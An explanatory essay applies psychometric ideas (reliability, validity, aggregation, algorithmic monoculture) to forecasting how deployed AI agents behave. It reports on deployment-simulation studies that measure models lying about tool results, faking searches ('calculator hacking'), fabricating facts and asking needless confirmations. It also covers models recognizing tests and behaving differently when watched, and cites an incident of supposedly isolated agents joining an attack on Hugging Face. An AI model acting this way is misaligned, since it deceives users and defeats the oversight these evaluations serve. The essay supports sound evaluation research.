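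### What repetition leaves open

All 30 runs share one prompt, so they can't reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompt. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 could work out what somebody with a false belief would think. The model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it. Resetting the model and repeating one version of the story many times would have measured its accuracy on that version precisely, but wouldn't have shown how different its accuracy was on the other.

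So a high reliability can mean several things. In another paper, Lin distinguishes agreement between repeats of one prompt, agreement between different versions of a test, and agreement among a test's items. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, notes that researchers often compute reliability within a single model, using its answers to varied prompts in place of a population of people. A buyer should ask what the researcher varied before relying on a reliability of .93.

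A test can also be reliable without being valid. The models' self-descriptions that Contreras collected were very stable from run to run (.965 or higher), so he had measured them almost perfectly, but they barely matched human ratings.

Caching can also spoil repeated runs, as it did Anand's first repeats. If software returns a stored answer whenever it receives an identical request, thirty runs are one run and 29 copies, and the Spearman–Brown formula no longer applies. A tester can check for caching by looking for long answers that match word for word at a temperature where they should differ.

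An agent with lasting memory can remember earlier trials, as Mr. Brown would without the brainwashing. But unlike an employer, the company can copy an experienced agent's notes and start each of 30 trials from that exact point. The result applies only to an agent with those notes.

### Running a copy on the real work

So far the company has only measured the agent's performance in the game more precisely. It still has to show that a reliable score predicts whether the agent keeps agreements, and it has no correlation between the two.

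The company can avoid this problem by testing a copy of the agent. Suppose it has records of 4,000 past negotiations in which a better offer arrived after a deal. It cuts each record off at that point, gives it to a copy of the agent, and reads what the copy writes next. If the copy abandons the deal in 240 cases, the company forecasts that the deployed agent will abandon 6% of such deals, with a 95% interval from about 5.3% to 6.7%. The company uses the sample rate directly as its forecast, so it doesn't need a validity coefficient to turn a game score into one.

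The closest equivalent in hiring is a trial period, but the employer gets only one, and the employee knows about it. The interval in the company's forecast covers only chance, so it is too narrow if next year's suppliers behave differently. Cutting a record off also hides what the agent might have done earlier, since a more careful agent might never have made the deal.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

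OpenAI has tried this method on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often each unwanted behavior would occur across all real use of a model.

The researchers started from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They picked user messages at random and deleted everything that followed each one. The new model then wrote the next answer. An automated audit searched these answers for new kinds of misbehavior, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each answer for known ones. The share of answers with a given behavior was the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model was released, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with it and compared the two rates.

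The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The data contained no personal identifiers. The graders looked for 20 categories of behavior. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing facts.

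The researchers registered their forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, in advance. After its release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among categories both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and the usual test for seven (54%).

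Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the methods disagreed on only five of them, though the simulation was right in all five. Three of those five involved extremism, which the usual test had not found in any model, so it predicted no change. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time for changes of at least a factor of 1.5.

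Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Across 60 category-release pairs, forecast and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

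| Behavior | Rate for the previous model | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

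Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It gave the better forecast in 11 categories, but its average score under the registered rule was slightly worse (p = .66 for the hypothesis that it was better). Its forecast for lying about tools is impressive, since that rate had tripled. It gave the better forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The simulation is useful if large changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

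The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate. Calculator hacking was also one of the method's successes. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that model's release.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own real traffic again. The weights and conversations were the same as in deployment, so any remaining difference came from the surroundings, such as the sampling software or the tools. These differences caused most of the largest errors. If the test had reproduced the surroundings perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. So an exact copy of the weights isn't enough, and the copy has to include the whole configuration that runs in deployment.

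This is harder for agents, which may make hundreds of calls to outside tools. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and an imitated continuation and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

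The method has other limits. It regenerates only one answer per conversation, although early trials with several answers showed no clear improvement. It assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Rates can also drift during a single deployment. The method can't measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

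### Why .91 is not three times as good as .30

The correlation of .91 in OpenAI's study is far higher than any in the human record, where .30 is respectable, but the two kinds of study use different units. In a hiring study, each unit is a person, and everyone is measured on the same outcome. In OpenAI's study, each unit is a category of behavior in one release, and some categories are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the actual rates ranged from 2 per 100,000 answers (remarks in its reasoning that it was being evaluated) to 322 per 100,000 (fabricated facts).

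Anyone who knows roughly which behaviors are common will get a high correlation from such data. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the actual rates at about .88 on a logarithmic scale. Using the previous model's rates as the forecasts gives a correlation of about .87. Similarly, an employer who had never met a new hire could forecast how often the person will answer emails, arrive late and steal from the till, and the forecasts would correlate very highly with what happens.

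This is the same mixture as in the formula for r total, with categories in place of models. Differences between categories account for nearly all the variance, so they determine the correlation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a related way to misread a statistic. An AI judge's reliability of .52 came largely from the set of responses being scored, so a judge that made no errors would have received the same value.

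Changes in rates are a fairer measure because they remove lasting differences between categories. Williams and colleagues list the simulated and actual changes for nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. On a logarithmic scale, the two correlate at about .60 across the 27 comparisons, or .54 without extremism, whose rates in the older models rest on very few cases. The simulation therefore contains real information about what is new in a model. But this figure can't be compared with a human validity of .30 either, because it measures how well the method forecasts changes in the rates of different behaviors, while an employer wants to know which applicant will do better at the same job.

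### The version with public data

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study, provides a figure closer to the kind used for human tests. Sheahan and Carroll asked whether outsiders could run the simulation without OpenAI's private records. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share in return for free access to older models. Five OpenAI models wrote new final answers to about 100,000 of these conversations, and graders checked the answers for 19 categories of behavior.

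The forecast and actual rates correlated at .65, again across categories. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each category, once by their rate on WildChat and once by their rate in real use. The two rankings correlated at .57 on average over 18 categories. These within-category correlations compare models on the same outcome, as a hiring study compares people.

Williams and colleagues report a similar comparison among the GPT-5 models, in which WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. The arcsine formula also relates a correlation to the chance that the higher scorer of a random pair does better on the outcome. By that formula, 63.9% corresponds to a correlation of about .42, which happens to equal the revised figure for structured interviews. The 63.9% and the correlation derived from it are very uncertain because they come from a handful of closely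 related models by one developer, and they may not hold for a choice between developers.

The public version was worst where the old conversations least resemble current use. Its errors were about 37 times as large for six categories connected with agents and tools as for the rest. The purchasing company's agent does that kind of work, so recent records of its negotiations would be a much better source for the company's forecast than a public collection of chats.

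Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from four developers. For 11 of the models, the ranking on WildChat agreed almost perfectly (.97) with a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. Agreement between two tests doesn't show that either predicts conduct in deployment. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly reflect common, minor failures.

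### Evaluation awareness

A model in a fresh context has no memory of the last test, but it keeps what it learned in training, including how subjects behaved in famous experiments. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judged the length of lines after others had given an obviously wrong answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) points out that a model that goes along with the group may be doing what subjects in that experiment are supposed to do. It distinguishes this from the possibility that the name of an experiment in the prompt works as a hint about how to behave.

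The prisoner's dilemma is at least as famous, so the company should expect its agent to recognize the game, but it can't predict from this whether recognition will raise or lower the score. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tested models on the Trust Game, in which one player sends money that grows on the way and the other decides how much to return. Two models identified the game most of the time, but neither reproduced people's choices.

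A model can also recognize that it is in a test without knowing which one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it by showing GPT-5.2 records of its own behavior and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

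A model that can spot tests when asked may not think about them unasked, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning. In tests of deception and cheating, it explicitly mentioned being in such a test in 1% to 27% of cases, and it reasoned about how someone might check or score its behavior in 62% to 76%. In real conversations, the rates were 0.018% and 0.12%. Automated monitors also judged that such thoughts influenced its decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployments.

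A simple formula shows the damage this can do. Let a be the share of situations that the agent takes for tests, pT its propensity to cooperate in those, and pR its propensity in the rest. Then

cooperation rate = a pT + (1 − a) pR

Suppose the agent cooperates 95% of the time when it thinks it is in a test (pT = .95) and 60% of the time when it thinks the negotiation is real (pR = .60). If it recognizes 99% of test games as tests, it will cooperate in about 95% of them. If it mistakes 5% of real negotiations for tests, it will cooperate in about 62% of them. Running more test games would make the company more confident in the 95% figure, which overstates how often the agent cooperates in real negotiations.

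Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem because its conversations are real up to the last answer. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. A model could still behave differently in the simulation if it found some other cue that it was being tested.

### Job applicants know too

People taking a hiring test always know that they are being tested. Applicants try to seem more careful and friendly than they are, and employers expect it. The human coefficients are still valid because they come from comparing such scores with later conduct, so if self-presentation makes a test worse at predicting, its coefficient is already lower. This correction is imperfect because most of the studies behind the current figures tested existing employees, who had less reason to impress anyone.

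Self-presentation also harms a ranking less than it harms a forecast of a rate. If every applicant adds five points to his score, the correlation with job performance stays the same. It falls only if some applicants exaggerate more than others in a way unrelated to their performance. Similarly, if every model cooperates 30 percentage points more often in tests than in real use, a buyer can still use the game to choose the most cooperative one. But a buyer who uses the score to forecast how often that model will cooperate will overestimate the rate by 30 points.

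A validity coefficient for AI would reflect evaluation awareness in the same way if it were based on both scores on recognizable tests and conduct in real use. It would apply to models that recognize tests about as often, and react about as strongly, as those in the study. The purchasing company has no such coefficient. Its agent scored .82 in a game that it very probably recognized, and the company can't tell from that score how much of the cooperation was a response to being tested.

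## One prediction error shared by every copy

Suppose the purchasing company correlates many models' game scores with their later conduct in real negotiations and finds a validity coefficient of .30. Employers find a coefficient of that size useful when they hire people, but they fill 100 posts with 100 different people, while the company plans to fill all 100 with copies of one agent.

### How errors average out

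In standard units, the forecast for a hire is rX, and its error has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). At r = .30, the standard deviation is √.91, or about .95, compared with 1 without the test.

The test helps anyway, because an employer mostly cares about the total. Let σ² be the variance of the error in one post and ρ the correlation between the errors in any two posts. The variance of the sum of N errors consists of N variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

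Var(mean error) = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

More hires shrink the second term but don't affect the first.

If all 100 hires scored one standard deviation above average, the employer expects their outcomes to be .30 standard deviations above average. With independent errors, ρ is zero and the mean error has a standard deviation of .95/10, or about .10. About 38% of the individual hires will have below-average outcomes, but the chance that the group's mean outcome is below average is about one in a thousand.

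If one model with the same score fills all 100 posts and makes the same error in each, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation stays at .95. The group then has a 38% chance of falling below average, the same as a single hire.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | SD of mean error, 100 posts | SD of mean error, 10,000 posts | Chance that 100 posts average below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .10 | .01 | 0.1% |
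| .01 | .13 | .10 | 1% |
| .10 | .31 | .30 | 17% |
| .23 | .47 | .46 | 26% |
| .50 | .68 | .67 | 33% |
| 1 | .95 | .95 | 38% |

The second row matters for people because a recession, or a coaching school that inflates everyone's test scores, gives human hires some shared error too. With 10,000 employees, even a ρ of .01 makes the mean error ten times as large as it would be if their errors were independent. Copies probably share much more error than people do, but the difference is one of degree.

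### What the copies have in common

A ρ of 1 is an extreme case. The error in one post has two parts:

error = (agent's average − forecast) + (outcome in this post − agent's average)

The first part of the prediction error is the same for every copy. It covers anything in the weights, system prompt or tools that the game score didn't predict, such as a habit of dropping a deal once a supplier is a day late. The second part comes from the particular supplier, the offers that arrive, the notes in that copy's memory and random token sampling.

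Suppose differences between agents account for 30% of the variance in posts' outcomes, and the posts' circumstances for the other 70%. With r = .30, the game score explains .09 of the variance. All of that comes out of the agents' 30%, because the score is the same for every copy. This leaves .21 shared and .70 separate, so ρ is .21/.91, or .23. Over 100 posts the mean error has a variance of .21 + .70/100, which gives a standard deviation of .47. If m is the agents' share of the variance, the general formula is

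ρ = (m − r²)/(1 − r²)

A better test is therefore worth more to a company that uses copies. Raising r from .30 to .50 cuts the standard deviation of the mean error from .47 to .24 for 100 copies, but only from .095 to .087 for 100 independent hires. The expected outcome rises equally in both cases.

The value of ρ also depends on how similar the posts are. If the agent breaks its word only when a rival offer is at least 20% better, its lapses will look unrelated in an ordinary month. But in a week when market prices drop by a quarter, every copy will face the same temptation at once. A ρ estimated in ordinary months would be far too low for that week.

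### Whether the same coefficient gives less assurance

A validity coefficient of .30 leaves most of the variation in performance unpredicted, for models as for people. When a company hires many different people, their prediction errors mostly cancel out, but the error shared by every copy of a model remains however many copies the company runs. A coefficient of .30 is therefore less informative about the total outcome when one model does all the work.

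I think the arithmetic is sound, but it concerns the spread of outcomes, and the expected outcome is .30 above average either way.

A company that would go under if its agent alienated every supplier at once has good reason to care that every copy shares the same error, though a company that can absorb a bad year loses nothing from this.

The size of the shared error also depends on how much models differ. If the company's coefficient compares models by their averages over thousands of negotiations, the posts' circumstances have already averaged out, and all the remaining error is shared. But the .95 is then a fraction of the standard deviation between models, which may be small. Suppose rates of kept agreements have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among human negotiators and 1 point among models. The mean error for 100 independent people and the error for one model are then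 both about 0.95 points. If the standard deviation among models were 5 points, the error for one model would be five times as large as the mean error for the 100 people.

Another reply is that a company can detect a fault sooner when every copy has it. In the example with a ρ of .23, the shared error has a standard deviation of .46. Averaging the outcomes of 100 posts measures it with a standard error of √.70/10, or .08, so the company would notice a typical shared error quickly. The company could also try two models with equal scores and unrelated errors, then keep the better one. It would gain .56 × .46, or .26 of a standard deviation, on average (.56 is the expected value of the larger of two standard normal draws), which is nearly as much as the .30 it gained from the test. An employer can't do this with people, because the employer learns little about the other 99 hires from a trial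 of one.

This works only if the company sees the outcomes before the damage is done. A trial in ordinary months wouldn't reveal what the agent does when prices drop. The company also needs something to compare the agent with. If every buyer's agent loses the same suppliers, the losses may look like the result of a difficult market.

Repairs are quick for the same reason. An edit to the system prompt, good or bad, reaches all 100 copies the same day, whereas retraining 100 people takes months and works better on some than on others. But customers can edit only the configuration and must wait for the developer to fix a fault in the weights.

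### When many buyers run the same model

The company's suppliers face a related problem. A supplier whom one buyer treats badly can normally turn to another, but this helps less if both buyers use copies of the same agent. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy.

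"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" shows that monoculture can do harm even without a disease. In its model, two firms take turns hiring from one pool, each using an imperfect ranking of the candidates. If they share a ranking, the second firm gets that ranking's second choice. If each has its own, the second firm often gets its own first choice, which is better on average when the rankings are equally accurate. If the shared ranking is slightly more accurate than the private ones, then under fairly general conditions each firm does better by adopting it whatever the other does, yet the two hires together are worse than if both firms had kept their own rankings.

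The loss may be modest. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a result that when firms choose their rankings freely, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best possible total, and usually much closer to the best. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

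For the people on the receiving end, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, define a measure of outcome homogenization:

H = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, 0.1% of people should be failed by all three. If the observed rate is 2%, then H, the observed rate divided by the expected rate, is 20. In experiments, systems trained on the same data generally had a higher H than systems trained on separate samples from the same source. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects. On two image tasks, systems built on a shared model had a lower H than systems trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. So knowing that two systems share a component isn't enough to predict how much error they share.

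The largest study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applications were screened by the vendor pymetrics, which has job applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as trust and altruism. Its algorithms then recommend applicants to employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, compared with about 3% if the decisions had been independent at the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is also more than independent decisions would produce.

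The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people applying to related positions would need to apply to 25 to bring their risk of being rejected from every one below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The study compared its results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched what independent decisions would produce. This contrast probably overstates the effect of the shared vendor, because the invented résumés were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which gives employers more reason to reject the same people. Hedden and Raghavan add that human recruiters also share errors, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating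 people with foreign accents.

They also point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. That is a good answer for hiring, but it doesn't apply to the purchasing company's worry, because the number of broken agreements isn't fixed and a shared fault can increase it.

### How much mixing models helps

A company could spread its 100 posts across several models. This would work well if their errors were unrelated, but models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

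In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at .39 on average. By Kish's formula, the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/.39, or about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model (71.8%). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are worth 3.51 independent ones and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors.

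If forecasting errors were as closely related as these judging errors, and each model's copies shared their whole error, splitting the posts evenly among nine models would reduce the standard deviation of the mean error from .95 to .95 × √(.39 + .61/9), or about .65. Nine unrelated models would reduce it to .32. Ten models like those in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* would reduce it to about .51. On these figures, mixing models is worth doing, but it helps far less than hiring 100 people would. Forecasting whether a model will break agreements is also a different task from labeling sentences, so the forecasting errors could be more closely related than the labeling errors, or less.

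Some shared errors come from gaps in the training data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish these from errors that come from chance during training. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed can help with the chance errors but not with those from data gaps. If a rare type of case makes up 1% of the population, a dataset of 100 examples will miss it 37% of the time, and every model trained on that dataset may fail on it. With 500 examples, the probability of missing it falls below 1%.

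Agreement between models can also be a good sign. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open models from ten providers choose between pairs of invented job applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the models chose them less than half the time. If each model's preference were a coin flip, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The raw models excluded 5.6%. After post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, the same models excluded 17.3%. Most of the added agreement probably came from the models getting better at spotting the stronger applicant. But they also developed a shared bias against older people, and exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

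Researchers have to decide how much agreement to expect between models before they count agreement as shared error. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards on which Kim and colleagues had found that models often choose the same wrong answer. After they accounted for differences in question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

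This doesn't settle the matter, because they inferred a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, but the correlation reappeared as they added other developers' models. Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring difficulty from disagreement among people. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have reached, or 13.5% with a finer division of the questions.

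The purchasing company should use the whole correlation to forecast its own losses, because a negotiation that every model fails costs the same whether the cause is difficulty or a blind spot. When it compares models with people, it should exclude the part of the correlation that comes from difficulty people would face too.

### Copies that influence one another

The separate part of each copy's error can become shared if copies read one another's notes or messages. For example, one copy might record that a supplier can't be trusted, and every other copy might then drop its own deals with that supplier. In the earlier example, .21 of the variance was shared and .70 was separate. If contact between the copies makes half of the separate variance common to all of them, the shared variance rises to .56, and the standard deviation of the mean error over 100 posts rises from .47 to .75.

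Contact can also improve the average, as when one agent's warning saves the rest from a fraud. People influence their coworkers in both ways too, but a note in a shared memory can reach every copy within seconds, and identical agents are likely to react to it similarly. Attempts to keep agents apart can fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated joined the same attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

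A game that one agent plays alone can't measure this influence. If its agents will share a memory, the company could have 20 of them play with the memory on and then off, and compare how strongly their choices correlate in each case.

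## Outcomes added up over many deployments

A hiring study pairs each person's test score with one outcome, such as a supervisor's rating after a year. A model has no obvious single outcome, because thousands of deployers (companies or people who build something on a model) may use it in millions of conversations. A researcher has to reduce the outcomes of those conversations to one number before correlating it with a test score.

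### Four criteria

Suppose the developer of the purchasing company's agent sells the same model to many other buyers. The developer wants to know whether scores on the cooperation game predict bad conduct in real negotiations, and it could measure that conduct in four ways.

| Criterion | What it measures | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall deployment rate | How often the behavior occurs over all use | A developer comparing two releases |
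| Rate for each deployer | How often it occurs in one buyer's use | That buyer |
| Worst deployer's rate | The highest of the buyers' rates | An insurer or regulator |
| Occurrence | Whether it ever happens at all | Anyone worried about a disaster |

Any large deployment will include some broken agreements, so checking whether one ever occurs is useless. That check makes sense for an outcome like an agent sending a company's entire cash reserve to a fraudster.

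The same test can forecast the overall failure rate well but forecast very badly whether a rare failure will ever occur. Suppose the developer runs two models on 10,000 negotiations drawn at random from all use, and each breaks 48 agreements. Each model's overall rate is then estimated at 0.48%, with a 95% interval from about 0.35% to 0.64%, which is good enough for most purposes. Neither model gives away the cash reserve during the test. But suppose one would do so once in ten million negotiations and the other once in 100 billion. The test will almost certainly not reveal this failure in either model, yet over a billion negotiations the first will give away the reserve about 100 times, while the second has a 1% chance of doing it even once.

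A validity coefficient for occurrence is hard to estimate. If only one of 25 models has ever given away a cash reserve, the whole correlation depends on that model. If none has, the outcomes don't vary and r is undefined.

### Why totals are easier to predict

In 1968, Walter Mischel contended that situations influence what people do much more than personality traits do. *Consistency Within and Across Situations*, a chapter on psychological measurement, describes Seymour Epstein's reply that traits looked weak because researchers had averaged too few observations. In a series of studies published in 1979, Epstein averaged more observations and found that measures of behavior, self-reports and ratings by others could correlate above the usual ceiling of about .30. He concluded that single items of behavior are usually too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait.

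In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) found the same contrast in everyday moods. They gave 42 students watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks, and the students reported how they felt a total of 3,512 times. Single reports were seldom very consistent, but averages were, with a three-week stability of .79 for good moods and .81 for bad ones.

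Diener and Larsen also suggest why earlier studies had disagreed. Raters' judgments of how angry or apathetic delinquents were had correlated at .42 to .52 across settings, while single acts of punctuality had hardly correlated at all. A rater has seen someone on many occasions and averages them without being asked to. Supervisors do the same when they rate employees, so the outcomes in hiring studies are already a kind of average.

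The effect of averaging is easy to calculate. Let r₁ be the correlation between a model's test score and the outcome of one negotiation, and let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two negotiations by the same model. If we average k negotiations, the covariance with the test score stays the same, but the variance of the outcome falls from 1 to [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. The correlation with the average is therefore

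rₖ = r₁ / √([1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k)

With r₁ = .10 and ρ = .05, it rises like this:

| Negotiations per model | Correlation with the test score |
|---|---|
| 1 | .10 |
| 10 | .26 |
| 100 | .41 |
| 1,000 | .44 |
| No limit | .45 |

The limit is r₁/√ρ, the correlation between the test score and the model's long-run average. A test that correlates at only .01 with single negotiations would have a limit of .32 if ρ were .001. No employee produces a million comparable outcomes, so AI researchers can get much closer to this limit than industrial psychologists can.

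Epstein warned, however, that inappropriate aggregation throws away information and can even reduce reliability and validity.

### From people to states to regions

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), by the sociologist Robinson, showed how misleading a correlation between totals can be. Robinson used the 1930 US census to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth across individuals aged ten and over, across percentages for the 48 states, and across percentages for the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions.

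| Unit | Being Black and illiteracy | Foreign birth and illiteracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person | .203 | .118 |
| State | .773 | −.526 |
| Division | .946 | −.619 |

About 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate. Despite this gap, the correlation between race and illiteracy was low among individuals, because most people in both groups could read. Statewide percentages average out the differences between residents and leave the differences between states, and at that level the correlation was much stronger. Merging states into larger divisions averaged out still more variation.

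The figures for foreign birth are worse, because the correlation changes sign. Immigrants were about three times as likely to be illiterate as people born in the country (10% against 3%), but states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Immigrants had presumably settled mostly in states with better schools. Robinson concluded that researchers can't substitute correlations between areas for correlations between individuals. His equation linking the two is the same as the one for r total, with states in place of models.

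In the example with r₁ = .10, the test correlates .44 with models' averages over 1,000 negotiations, so it explains about 20% of the variance in those averages but 1% of the variance in single negotiations. A developer choosing a model for millions of negotiations can rely on the higher correlation, but a supplier about to sign one contract can't, because that contract's outcome also depends on the rival offers, the buyer's prompt and luck, whose effects average out over many negotiations.

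The sign of the correlation can change for models too. Suppose two companies use the same two agents, one with a high game score and one with a low score. At the company in an easy market, the high scorer breaks 0.5% of its agreements and the low scorer 1%. At the company in a difficult market, the rates are 3% and 6%. The high scorer breaks agreements half as often as the low scorer at both companies. But suppose the companies make equally many agreements, and the high scorer handles 90% of those in the difficult market and 10% of those in the easy one. It then breaks 2.75% of its agreements overall, while the low scorer breaks 1.5%. A researcher who had only the overall rates would conclude that cooperating in the game predicts broken agreements.

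### What an average hides

An overall rate is a weighted average of the deployers' rates. If deployer j accounts for a share wⱼ of all use and has a rate pⱼ, then

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + ...

Suppose three deployers use a model for a million agreements in total.

| Deployer | Share of use | Rate of broken agreements | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
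| Medium | 9% | 1% | 900 |
| Small | 1% | 30% | 3,000 |
| All | 100% | 0.48% | 4,800 |

The overall rate of 0.48% is not typical of any of these deployers. It is almost five times the large deployer's rate, and the small deployer's rate is more than 60 times the overall rate. The small deployer accounts for about 63% of the broken agreements but only 1% of the use. Perhaps its system prompt tells the agent to get the lowest price by any means.

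If the small deployer's business grows to 5% of all use and the large one's share shrinks to 86%, the overall rate rises to 1.68%, three and a half times what it was, even though the model and the prompts haven't changed. If the small deployer goes bankrupt instead, the rate falls to 0.18%. A forecast of the overall rate is therefore partly a forecast of who will use the model, which a test of the model can't provide. OpenAI's deployment simulation makes a similar forecast when it assumes that future conversations will resemble recent ones.

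A developer that records the rate for each deployer can at least recalculate the total if the mix of deployers changes. In a random sample of 10,000 agreements, about 100 would come from the small deployer, and about 30 of those would be broken, so sorting the results by deployer would make the problem obvious. Without that sorting, the model would look the same as one that breaks 0.48% of agreements for every deployer.

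Sorting works less well when there are many deployers. One that accounts for 1 in 100,000 agreements has only a 10% chance of appearing in the sample. Testing every deployer separately creates a different problem, because the worst result among many small samples is partly due to chance. Suppose 1,000 deployers all have a true rate of 0.5% and the developer runs 100 trials for each. There is about an 80% chance that at least one will show a rate of 4% or more, eight times its true rate. The developer should therefore retest the worst deployers before drawing conclusions about them.

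### A million trials without a failure

For rare behaviors, the usual test result is zero, which still puts a limit on the true rate. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = .05
p ≈ −ln(.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model completes a million trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three per million, at 95% confidence. That rate would produce about 3,000 failures over a billion uses, though the true number could also be zero. To be 95% confident of less than one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion trials without a failure, more than the number of uses in the deployment.

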